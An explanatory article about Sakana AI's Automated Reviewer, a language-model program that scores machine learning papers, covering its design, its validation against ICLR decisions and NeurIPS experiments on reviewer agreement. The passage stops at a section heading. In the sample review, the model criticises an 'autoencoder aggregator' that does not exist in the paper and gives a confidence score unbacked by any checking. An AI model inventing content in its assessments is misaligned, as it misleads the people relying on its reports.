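# Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer for judging AI-generated papers

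## Conference peer review and the system that writes the papers

The Automated Reviewer is a program that uses a language model to review machine learning papers. It takes a paper's PDF as input and returns numerical scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict of accept or reject. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, built it with academics at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute in Toronto. They built it to grade papers written by The AI Scientist, the same group's system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results.

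The group needed an automatic grader because The AI Scientist produces papers faster than people can read them. In *The AI Scientist*, the first preprint about the system, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported that it could produce hundreds of papers a week for less than $15 each. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences, reviewers handled an average of 2.6 papers each, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2025). At that rate, giving 300 papers three reviews each would take about 350 reviewers. Sakana AI says the Automated Reviewer is meant to evaluate AI-generated science at scale "without exhausting human reviewers".

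Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, also had a research reason for using the Automated Reviewer. They wanted to know whether The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on a newer model or gets more computing time. Answering that requires grading many papers to the same standard.

The Automated Reviewer in the 2026 study is o4-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2025, given prompts that ask for a conference review. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each candidate a probability, written p(x_t | x_<t; θ), where θ stands for the numbers adjusted in training. To produce text, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. A prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. Everything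 the model writes depends on the prompt, so the same model can write code under one prompt and criticise a paper under another.

### How a conference reviews a paper

In computer science, the most prestigious place to publish is usually a conference rather than a journal, and conferences choose papers by peer review. At ICLR, the most relevant conference here, authors upload a paper by a deadline and the organisers assign it to reviewers, normally at least three. The reviewers are other researchers in the field, and they do not see the authors' names. Many also have papers in the same round. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2025 required nearly every submission to have at least one author who had signed up to review.

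In its reviewer guide, ICLR asked that year's reviewers to work out what question the paper tackles, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the result adds anything of value. In the written review, they summarise the paper, list its strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection, and ask the authors questions. They also give separate numerical scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall rating, and a score for their own confidence, as *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) explains.

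Authors get about two weeks to reply and revise the paper, and reviewers can change their scores in response. Scores go up on average, and at ICLR 2025 the mean rose from 4.78 before the discussion to 5.14 after it.

An area chair is a researcher who oversees a paper's review and recommends whether to accept it. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* for 2025, each area chair handles a batch of papers (14 on average that year), and their many duties include chasing late reviewers, moderating the discussion, and calling a meeting for each borderline paper. The area chair then writes a meta-review, a short text that summarizes the reviews and discussion and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. More senior chairs then take part in the final decision.

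No formula converts scores into decisions. Under the guidelines, area chairs are to base decisions on the reviews and the quality of the paper, without being shown how scores are distributed across the conference, and they may give less weight to a reviewer who refuses to attend a meeting. Reviewers of the same paper also often disagree. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) found a correlation of 0.40 between scores across all pairs of reviews of the same ICLR paper from 2017 to 2024. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The correlation would probably be lower if reviewers could not adjust their scores after reading each other's reviews.

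A conference decision is a human judgement based on several partly conflicting opinions, the authors' replies and revisions made during review. The Automated Reviewer works from the manuscript. When its verdict differs from the conference's, the program may be wrong, but the people who made the decision may also have had information that was not in the manuscript, or may have judged a close case differently.

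### Workshops and main conferences

A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a main conference and devoted to one theme, with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. ICLR 2025 had 40 workshops. The workshop in the 2026 study, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), collects negative results, meaning cases where deep learning did not work as expected from the literature.

Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance and shorter papers than the main conference. The ICBINB workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32% (3,704 of 11,603). Under ICBINB's reviewer guidelines, papers could be up to four pages long, compared with six to ten for the main text of a conference paper, and reviewers were to judge rigour, clarity, the novelty of the negative result and its fit with the theme.

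The group submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to ICBINB, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The group judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. Both results limit what it means to say that a paper by The AI Scientist passed peer review.

### Why the evidence comes from ICLR

Testing whether a program agrees with a conference's decisions requires papers with known outcomes, and the rejected papers matter as much as the accepted ones. If only accepted papers were public, a program that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

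Most conferences do not routinely release reviews of rejected papers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which is larger than ICLR and is the source of the review form that the Automated Reviewer follows, tells its reviewers that reviews of accepted papers will become public, but it lets authors choose whether to release reviews of rejected ones. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) similarly publishes reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors opt in. An archive that depends on authors opting in is likely to underrepresent rejected papers, since authors have little reason to publicize a rejection.

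ICLR publishes its papers, reviews, discussions and decisions on OpenReview, a website that hosts peer review, and they stay there even if the paper is rejected. González-Márquez and Kobak collected 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024 with their scores and decisions, and the 2026 study cites this dataset as its source of human verdicts. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) compared possible sources for research on peer review and also chose ICLR, because its records were complete from 2017 to 2025, while many of those from NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences lacked meta-reviews or final decisions. According to Lu and colleagues, ICLR is the only main machine learning conference that releases all its accept and reject decisions.

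A model trained on text from the open web may have already seen the papers in ICLR's archive and their outcomes, so its correct verdicts could partly come from memory. Each paper also has just one decision, so the archive can't be used to measure how often a second committee would have decided differently. For that comparison, the 2026 study had to use a figure from a NeurIPS experiment on a different set of papers.

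Withdrawals also complicate the acceptance rate. In a retrospective on its 2026 round, ICLR reported a rate of 27.4%, or 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organisers removed another 779 for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. Anyone who builds a test set from such records has to decide which of these populations it should resemble, and the choice changes how well a program that rejects everything appears to perform.

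### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist works in four phases. First, it builds an archive of research ideas within a subfield that the user names, and searches Semantic Scholar, a search service for scientific papers, to discard ideas too close to published work. Next, it runs experiments and plots the results, taking notes throughout. It then uses the notes and plots to write a paper with citations in the usual conference format. Finally, the Automated Reviewer reviews the paper.

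The system has two modes, which differ mainly in how they handle experiments. In the template-based mode, people supply working code, for example code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and The AI Scientist modifies it through a planned series of up to five experiments. In the template-free mode, it writes its own code from scratch. It tries many versions of an experiment in parallel, repairs some that crash, and builds on the most promising of the rest. Producing a paper in this mode takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

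Reviewing is the last step in this sequence, but in the 2024 design its results could also influence which ideas the system tried next. The model consulted an archive when it proposed new ideas, and that archive could include the review scores of earlier papers.

### Publication and competing interests

The first preprint, from August 2024, described the template-based mode and an earlier Automated Reviewer that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues tested that reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. The template-free mode and the workshop submissions followed in 2025. *Nature* received the combined paper on 8 July 2025, accepted it on 11 February 2026 and published it online on 25 March 2026. The published paper covers the o4-mini version of the reviewer and includes a new validation.

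Six of the *Nature* paper's eight authors (Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange, Yutaro Yamada, Shengran Hu and David Ha) declare that they are employees of Sakana AI or consultants for it. The principal investigator, Jeff Clune of UBC, is affiliated with the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind. According to the competing-interests declaration, the project has no connection to Google DeepMind, Clune receives no money from Sakana AI, and UBC reviewed and approved these arrangements under its conflict-of-interest policies. The remaining author, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, declares no competing interests.

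The people who built the paper-writing system also built its grader and ran the test used to validate the grader. Cong Lu, for example, coded core parts of both. This overlap is fairly common in machine learning, and outsiders can partly compensate for it by repeating the validation, since the group has released the code and ICLR's decisions are public.

### The argument

The group uses the Automated Reviewer to support a claim about AI research in general, namely that systems like The AI Scientist are getting better at it and will go on doing so. The reasoning runs as follows:

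1. On papers written by people, the Automated Reviewer agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other.
2. Its scores are therefore a fair measure of quality for papers written by The AI Scientist.
3. Those scores rise when The AI Scientist runs on newer models or gets more computing time, so the research is improving.

Sakana AI's direct comparison with human decisions covers only human-written papers. It extends the result to AI-written papers by inference, in a single sentence of its announcement, where it writes that the results suggest the reviewer is as reliable as people at scoring "newly written AI papers". The phrase is ambiguous, because "AI papers" in the previous sentence means human-written papers about AI that appeared at ICLR, while the next paragraph is about reviewing papers that AI models generated. Reliability on human-written papers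 would carry over to AI-generated ones if the reviewer responds to the quality of the research itself. It might not carry over if the reviewer responds to features that usually accompany good research in human-written papers, such as fluent prose and a conventional structure, because a language model can supply those even when the experiment is poor.

The main validation results are based on accept-or-reject decisions, but the group tracks average scores from one model to the next. UBC Science's press release *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) also describes the program's review scores as similar to those of human evaluators. A program could make accept-or-reject decisions about as well as people do and still judge poorly whether a paper that scores 4 is better than one that scores 3.5.

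The conclusion about improving research requires the strongest assumption about the scores, which is that a higher score means sounder work and not only a more convincing manuscript. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, experimental errors and inaccurate citations among the common failures of The AI Scientist. Several of these are hard for a person or a program to spot from a PDF without running the code or looking up the references.

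## How the Automated Reviewer turns a PDF into a verdict

For each paper, the Automated Reviewer runs o4-mini six times. The first five runs each produce a complete review, and the sixth merges those reviews into one and gives the verdict. Lu and colleagues print the prompts in the supplement to their 2026 study.

### Writing one review

The Automated Reviewer first extracts the raw text from a PDF with PyMuPDF, a software library. It then gives o4-mini a prompt with two parts. The one-sentence system prompt assigns the model the role of an AI researcher reviewing a submission to a prestigious machine learning venue. The main prompt contains the review form, guidance for filling it in and the paper's text. It also has a slot for example reviews written by people, which the final version leaves empty.

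The form comes from the NeurIPS 2022 reviewer guidelines. Reviewers write a summary that the paper's authors would agree with, then describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses in originality, quality, clarity and significance. They also list questions whose answers could change their opinion, judge whether the authors have dealt with limitations and possible harms, and flag ethical problems. They score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They score their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (they are certain, know the related work very well and have checked the mathematics carefully).

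The overall score runs from 1 (very strong reject) to 10 (award quality). NeurIPS labels 3 "reject", 4 "borderline reject", 5 "borderline accept" and 6 "weak accept". A 5 is for a technically solid paper whose merits outweigh its faults, and a 6 is for a solid paper with moderate to high impact and no major concerns. Under the guidelines, reviewers should use 4 and 5 sparingly.

The Automated Reviewer's output includes an accept or reject decision as a separate field. The NeurIPS form has no such field, because at a conference the area chair makes that recommendation. Nothing in the form ties the decision to the overall score, so the two can conflict.

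o4-mini returns the review as JSON, a format that stores each answer under a named field so that other software can read it. In a review that the group published in 2024, the summary, strengths and weaknesses come near the top, the overall score comes near the end and the decision comes last. The order matters because, by the time the model reaches the overall score, the criticisms it has already written are part of its input.

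### Combining five reviews

The same model writes all five reviews from the same prompt. The reviews differ because the model samples its tokens at random, and an early difference can affect everything after it. For example, one review might list a missing comparison as the first weakness and end with a score of 4, while another starts with a minor complaint about the writing and ends with a 5.

In the last run, a new system prompt gives o4-mini the role of area chair. It instructs the model to write a meta-review in the same format as the individual reviews, be "critical and cautious", find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. The prompt template includes the five reviews and the NeurIPS guidelines but not the paper, so the model, unlike a human area chair, can't check a reviewer's claim against the manuscript. If one review misdescribes the method, the model can catch the error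 only by comparing that review with the other four.

Averaging shows what five reviews can and can't fix. Suppose the score from run *i* is

s_i = q + b + e_i

where q is the score the paper deserves, b is the error that o4-mini makes on this paper every time, and e_i is the random error of that run. If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average of n scores has a mean squared error of

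b² + σ²/n

With five reviews, the standard deviation of the random part falls to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its single-review value, but b does not change. If b and σ are both one point, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.41 points for one review and 1.10 for five, and adding more reviews would never bring it below 1.

The five reviews all come from o4-mini, so they share the same training data, gaps in knowledge and any tendency to overrate a certain style of writing. Human reviewers' biases differ from person to person and partly cancel out. Lu and colleagues call the five reviews independent, which is true of the random draws, but five matching reviews from one model are much weaker evidence than five from different people. The instruction to find consensus can't correct an error that all five reviews contain.

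### What the input leaves out

Text extraction drops the images but keeps the captions and the numbers in tables, although the tables may lose their layout. The Automated Reviewer would therefore miss a plot that contradicts the text unless the caption revealed the contradiction. The template-free version of The AI Scientist uses GPT-4o, which can process images, to criticise its own plots and compare them with their captions, but the final version of the Automated Reviewer has no such step.

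The Automated Reviewer also does not see the code or the experiment logs. Lu and colleagues say they chose this deliberately to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair, since human reviewers usually judge the finished paper. They add that logs could make the reviews richer. The argument is reasonable for a test against human decisions, although human reviewers sometimes have more than the paper. The NeurIPS guidelines, for example, include advice on running submitted code safely. The argument is weaker for grading papers by The AI Scientist, because the group has the code and logs for every paper and the aim is to find out whether the research is good.

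The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature either. The review form includes questions about whether the work is new and whether it cites related work adequately, and o4-mini has to answer them from what it learned in training. It can't find a competing paper that came out after its knowledge cutoff, or an obscure one that barely appeared in its training data.

Finally, there is no rebuttal. The model writes questions for the authors, but nobody answers them and the scores stay as they are.

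### Choosing the model and the technique

Lu and colleagues compared four models and several additions to the basic prompt before settling on the final design. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A program that always gives the same verdict or guesses at random scores 0.5.

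The additions were these:

- **Figure reading:** a model that can process images supplies information about the figures.
- **Self-reflection:** the model gets its own review back and reconsiders it, once or twice.
- **Example reviews:** the prompt includes one or two reviews written by people.
- **Ensembles:** the model writes three or five reviews and then a meta-review.

The table gives the reported results. The figures in the last column follow directly from the two error rates, as 1 minus their average.

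| Configuration | Balanced accuracy, as reported | False positive rate (rejected papers it accepts) | False negative rate (accepted papers it rejects) | Balanced accuracy from the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.600 |
| o4-mini, one review | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.700 |
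| o4-mini + figure reading | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.710 |
| o4-mini + 1 self-reflection | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.685 |
| o4-mini + 2 self-reflections | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.715 |
| o4-mini + 1 example review | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.690 |
| o4-mini + 2 example reviews | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.675 |
| o4-mini, 3 reviews | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.710 |
| o4-mini, 5 reviews (final) | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.745 |

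The choice of model made the largest difference. In Lu and colleagues' table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had higher plain accuracy than o4-mini (0.68 against 0.65), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected fewer of the accepted papers, although the text says o4-mini was best on every metric. o4-mini was best at avoiding extremes. Under the same instructions, Claude accepted nearly everything and GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. Telling o4-mini in the prompt to accept when unsure, or to reject when unsure, also changed its error rates a lot.

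*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) also found only limited alignment between AI and human reviews. It tested AI reviews on papers from the 2025 ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences.

The differences between techniques are much harder to interpret. The 95% margins on reported balanced accuracy are mostly between ±0.10 and ±0.13, about what a test on 100 papers would give. Every o4-mini variant in the table falls within the margin of the others. If all the variants graded the same papers, they share some of the noise, so the differences are a little more reliable than the margins suggest, but not enough to rank the variants with any confidence.

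In the reported figures, balanced accuracy falls from 0.72 with one review to 0.66 with an ensemble of three, then rises to 0.77 with five. Averaging should instead have given most of its benefit by the third review, because three reviews remove two-thirds of the random variance and five remove four-fifths.

The way the group calculated the figure probably explains part of this. There were more rejected papers than accepted ones, so they discarded rejected papers at random until the numbers were equal, and the result depends partly on which papers remained. Calculating from the error rates gives values that differ less, with 0.700 for one review, 0.710 for three and 0.745 for five. The final design still scores highest, but its lead over the next best variant shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, and its lead over three reviews from 0.11 to 0.035.

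The published table also probably understates how well the reviewer did when it read figures. The table lists an F1 score of 0.46 for that version, compared with 0.62 for the basic one. (F1 combines the share of papers accepted by the reviewer that the conference also accepted with the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer also accepted.) But the two versions have almost the same error rates. With 35% of papers accepted, as in this test, the figure-reading version's error rates imply an F1 score of about 0.64, so the published number may have its digits swapped. Reading the figures seems to have made little difference to predicting conference decisions, though it could still help catch misleading plots, which the test did not measure.

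### Why the winning score fell in the main test

The final configuration scored 0.77 in the design tests. Lu and colleagues report 0.69 for the same configuration in the main test on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. A drop like this is common when people pick the best of several noisy results. Each score reflects both true performance and luck, and the configuration with the highest score is likely to have had good luck. The same luck is unlikely to recur in a new test, so the score tends to fall.

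A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all eight versions of o4-mini in the table were equally good, with a true balanced accuracy of 0.69. A margin of 0.11 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.056. The highest of eight independent measurements is on average 1.42 standard errors, or about 0.08, above the true value, so the expected winning score would be about 0.77.

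The match with the published figure is partly a coincidence. The eight measurements were probably not independent, which would make the effect smaller, and the random discarding of papers may also have contributed. Based on the error rates alone, the drop is from 0.745 to 0.69. Five reviews may well be slightly better than one, but 0.69 is the better estimate of the final version's performance because it comes from a larger test and the group did not select it from competing results.

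### The 2024 version

The earlier Automated Reviewer also used PyMuPDF, the NeurIPS form, five reviews and a meta-review. It ran on GPT-4o, went through five rounds of self-reflection and had one example review from ICLR's 2022 reviewer guidelines in its prompt. Lu and colleagues put the cost of each review at $0.25 to $0.50. Writing a paper cost about $10 to $15, so if that figure covers all five reviews, reviewing added at most 5% to the cost of a paper.

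In the 2024 tests, self-reflection and the example review each raised accuracy by about two percentage points, while using several reviews could reduce variance but did little for accuracy. The 2026 tests gave nearly the opposite result, and the group dropped self-reflection and the example and kept the five reviews. The results may have reversed because o4-mini is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer, and these steps may already serve the same purpose as self-reflection. The reversal could also be noise.

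The group had fewer usable models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave such high scores that they counted a paper as accepted only if it got at least an 8, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, often didn't follow the review form. In the README for the public code, Lu and colleagues recommend GPT-4o for reviewing and warn that all other models either review too positively or break the output format.

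The README's example command also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 0.1. At this low setting, the model usually picks the most likely tokens. File names in *AI-Scientist*, a copy of the code on the sharing site Hugging Face, show the same temperature for the stored ICLR reviews and indicate that the model received all pages of each paper. The README's instructions cover the GPT-4o version and give no settings for o4-mini. Anyone repeating the 2026 test would need to find those settings in the code or choose their own.

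### A sample review

The AI Scientist wrote "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" in its template-based mode, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It splits the network that removes the noise into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and trains the system to adjust the balance between them at each step. The experiments use four simple two-dimensional sets of points, including one shaped like a dinosaur. Lu and colleagues published the 2024 reviewer's full output for this paper.

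The review's summary describes the two branches and the adjustable balance, and reports better samples on four datasets. It makes no criticisms, following the form's instructions.

**Strengths.** There are three: the novelty of the approach, a "comprehensive" evaluation on several 2D datasets, and the adaptive weighting.

The review lists five weaknesses: the paper gives no theoretical justification for its design, the method takes much more computing time, some parts are unclear, the datasets are too limited, and there are too few tests of individual design choices. The complaint about the datasets is hard to reconcile with the praise for a comprehensive evaluation.

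Lu and colleagues consider the concerns valid, but note that The AI Scientist used simple datasets because they had allowed it no others, which the reviewer had no way of knowing. The paper also acknowledges the extra computation required. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors should generally get credit for being open about such limitations.

A stranger criticism in the review is that the paper does not clearly explain its "autoencoder aggregator". A later question mentions "different types of aggregators". Neither the research idea nor the code the group printed contains an autoencoder aggregator. The phrase may have come from the example review in the prompt, or the model may have made it up.

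The four questions largely repeat the weaknesses. They are requests for more theory, the effect of different aggregators, results on more complex data and ways to reduce computation. The group also credits the review with requesting more detail on a part of the network that contained an error, although the review did not identify the error.

**Limitations and ethics.** The review names the computing cost again, along with the narrow datasets and thin theory. It raises no ethical concerns.

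Soundness, presentation and contribution each get 3 out of 4, or "good". The output also gives originality a 4 and quality, clarity and significance a 3 each, although reviewers using the NeurIPS form comment on these four instead of scoring them. Confidence is 4 out of 5. A human reviewer's confidence score would reflect how well they know the field and understood the paper, but GPT-4o generates this number in the same way as the others, and it does not show that the program checked anything.

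The overall score is 5 and the decision is "Reject", although a 5 on the NeurIPS scale means that the reasons to accept the paper outweigh the reasons to reject it.

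## How often human review committees agree with each other

To claim that the Automated Reviewer is as good as people, Lu and colleagues needed a human score on the same task. The natural way to get one is to give papers to a second human committee and count how often it reaches the first committee's decision. ICLR's archive has only one decision per paper, so they took the human score from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021.

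### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS first ran such an experiment in 2014. That year's program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random but the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the field. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

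In 2021 the conference received more than five times as many papers as in 2014, and *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test to see whether decisions had become less consistent. About 10% of submissions (882 papers) went to two committees with separate reviewers and area chairs. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew which papers had a duplicate, whereas in 2014 the area chairs did. The organisers' full report, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), found that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers and estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference reran its review process. Both results are close to those from 2014.

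The 23% includes 118 withdrawn papers, which can't produce a disagreement. Lu and colleagues leave these out. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) does too, and reports that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining 764 papers. Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on 38.7%, so human review removed a little under a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

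The standard that Lu and colleagues call "human reviewers" is the performance of a whole committee. Each decision drew on several reviews (usually four, by Huang's estimate), a discussion, the authors' reply and an area chair's judgement. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, from which Huang calculates a correlation of about 0.26 between two individual reviewers from different committees. A single reviewer would do worse than a committee, so in this respect the comparison is a harder test for the Automated Reviewer than the term "human reviewers" suggests.

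### From counts to scores

All the human scores come from four counts:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A rejects | 96 | 462 | 558 |
| Total | 195 | 569 | 764 |

Lu and colleagues treat one committee's decisions (here, A's) as the correct answers and grade the other committee's decisions as if they were a program's predictions.

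| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all papers on which B matches A | 561/764 | 0.73 |
| Recall for accepts | Share of A's accepted papers that B accepts | 99/206 | 0.48 |
| Recall for rejects | Share of A's rejected papers that B rejects | 462/558 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate | Share of A's rejected papers that B accepts | 96/558 | 0.17 |
| False negative rate | Share of A's accepted papers that B rejects | 107/206 | 0.52 |
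| Precision | Share of B's accepted papers that A accepts | 99/195 | 0.51 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall for accepts | 198/401 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the two recalls | (0.481 + 0.828)/2 | 0.65 |

The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Here it equals twice the number of papers that both committees accepted, divided by the sum of the two committees' acceptance counts. It doesn't use the 462 shared rejections, and it depends partly on how many papers each committee accepts.

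Lu and colleagues also report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 if every accepted paper scores higher than every rejected one, and random scores would give 0.5. It is most useful for a reviewer that gives graded scores, because it does not depend on the cutoff for acceptance. If the reviewer only outputs yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

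Lu and colleagues report a human AUC of 0.65 and a human balanced accuracy of 0.66, although the two should be identical for yes-or-no decisions. The counts give 0.654 for both. The higher figure may come from randomly discarding rejected papers to even out the sample, which also affected the design tests. The two human results on samples evened out this way were 0.660 and 0.663. Treating committee B as correct also gives 0.66, so the choice of committee changes the figure as much as the discrepancy does.

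Both are small compared with the sampling error. Lu and colleagues give no margin of error for the human row, but with 206 accepted and 558 rejected papers, the 95% margin on balanced accuracy is about ±0.04. The 2014 counts give a balanced accuracy of 0.66 or 0.67, depending on which committee counts as correct, which is some evidence that the 2021 figure was not due to chance. In the 2021 data, counting the 118 withdrawn papers as shared rejections would raise human accuracy to 0.77 and balanced accuracy to 0.67.

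### The reviewer that always rejects

Committee B made the same decision as committee A on 561 of 764 papers, an accuracy of 0.734 when graded against committee A. A reviewer that rejected every paper without reading it would have matched committee A on 558, only three fewer, for an accuracy of 0.730.

Accuracy is misleading here because most papers are rejected, so a reviewer can score well by getting the rejections right even if it misjudges the accepted papers. Accuracy also depends on the share of papers that were rejected. In Lu and colleagues' two sets of ICLR papers, always rejecting has an accuracy of 0.65 for 2017–2024 and 0.56 for 2025.

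Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so the reviewer that always rejects scores only 0.5. Its F1 score is 0. Committee B is clearly better on both measures, which Lu and colleagues cite when they call the Automated Reviewer comparable to human reviewers.

### Why committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 review score as a sum of three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij

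Here f_i is the part of paper i's score that all reviewers share, b_j is how generous or harsh reviewer j is in general, and e_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The shared part and the personal part had almost the same variance, 1.28 and 1.27. After removing each reviewer's general harshness, about half the variation in scores came from opinions other reviewers did not share.

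The true personal share is probably larger than half. If it were half, the average of three reviews from one committee should have had a correlation of about 0.75 with the average from the other, since averaging cancels some of the personal part, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason the estimate is too low is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and adjust their scores, which looks like a shared view of quality in a model fitted to those scores. Huang raises the same problem with estimates based on ICLR scores.

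Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, avoided this by fitting their simulation of NeurIPS to the correlation between committees. To match it, they had to set the variance of the noise in each review to 2.45 times the variance of paper quality, so about 29% of the variation in a single score reflects shared judgement. That is close to the 0.26 that Huang derived from the 2021 experiment.

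Reviewers also notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate claims and compared the two committees. Only 34% of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A language model checked the concrete criticisms against the final version of each paper and found that 18% were clearly refuted. Some of those may have been correct at the time of review, because the authors could have fixed the problem afterwards.

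Some decisions are fairly predictable. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% is accepted 98% of the time and one in the bottom half 5% of the time. Most of the uncertainty is near the cutoff. A paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has about an even chance of acceptance, even though the conference has room for all of them. Committees agree even less about which papers are outstanding than about which to accept. In 2021, each committee chose between 25 and 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a spotlight, and their choices had three papers in common.

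### How well could a perfect reviewer do?

Randomness in committees' decisions limits how accurately anyone can predict them, however good their judgement. Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation can be used to estimate this limit. In it, a committee that accepts a quarter of submissions picks 63% of the papers that reviewers' shared judgement would place in the top quarter.

Suppose a perfect reviewer accepts exactly the true top quarter of 1,000 papers and is then graded against one such committee. Each accepts 250 papers, about 158 of them the same. The reviewer therefore accepts 63% of the papers the committee accepted and rejects 88% of those it rejected, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.75. Accepting more papers would raise this slightly, because balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally even though the committee accepts fewer papers than it rejects. Under the same model, the best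 cutoff accepts about 38% of papers and gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.78.

A second human committee has a balanced accuracy of about 0.67 in this simulation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reviewer would score somewhere between 0.75 and 0.8, so the usable range is narrow. A score of 0.66 is more than halfway from guessing to the best achievable score. A difference of a few hundredths can therefore represent a substantial difference in judgement, and a test needs a lot of papers to measure a gap that small.

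These numbers are for NeurIPS, while the Automated Reviewer has to predict ICLR decisions. No one has run a two-committee experiment at ICLR, but Huang estimated the result from public scores and decisions for 2017 to 2025. The method separates paper quality from reviewer noise, simulates two committees for each paper, and passes their scores through a model of how area chairs decide. By this estimate, 20% to 25% of ICLR decisions would have changed with different reviewers.

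The estimate is probably too low. When Huang applied the method to NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the experiment had found 26.6%. Letting the simulated area chairs make some random decisions closed most of the gap.

The NeurIPS 2021 figure of about 0.66 looks like a reasonable estimate for ICLR, though perhaps a little low. Huang's figures for ICLR 2024 imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.73 between two committees of four, noticeably higher than the human standard Lu and colleagues used. But the same method's prediction for NeurIPS 2021 implies 0.72, while the real committees reached only about 0.66, so most of the apparent difference between the conferences is likely to be an error in the method.

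### Agreement and correctness

"Human level" is a modest standard, since a reviewer can reach it while rejecting half of the papers the conference accepted. Reaching it also doesn't show that the reviewer's decisions are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references, but they would still be choosing badly.

Cortes and Lawrence found that, among papers accepted in 2014, review scores had essentially no correlation with citation counts seven years later (0.05, within the margin of error). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers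 were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

Agreement scores also don't show whether errors are random or systematic. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, a committee's average score correlates at 0.74 with paper quality, and the rest is noise that varies between committees. A program with the same correlation would predict decisions just as well even if all its errors favoured one kind of paper, such as papers with polished prose. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because then no type of paper loses out every time.

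## How often the Automated Reviewer agrees with conference decisions

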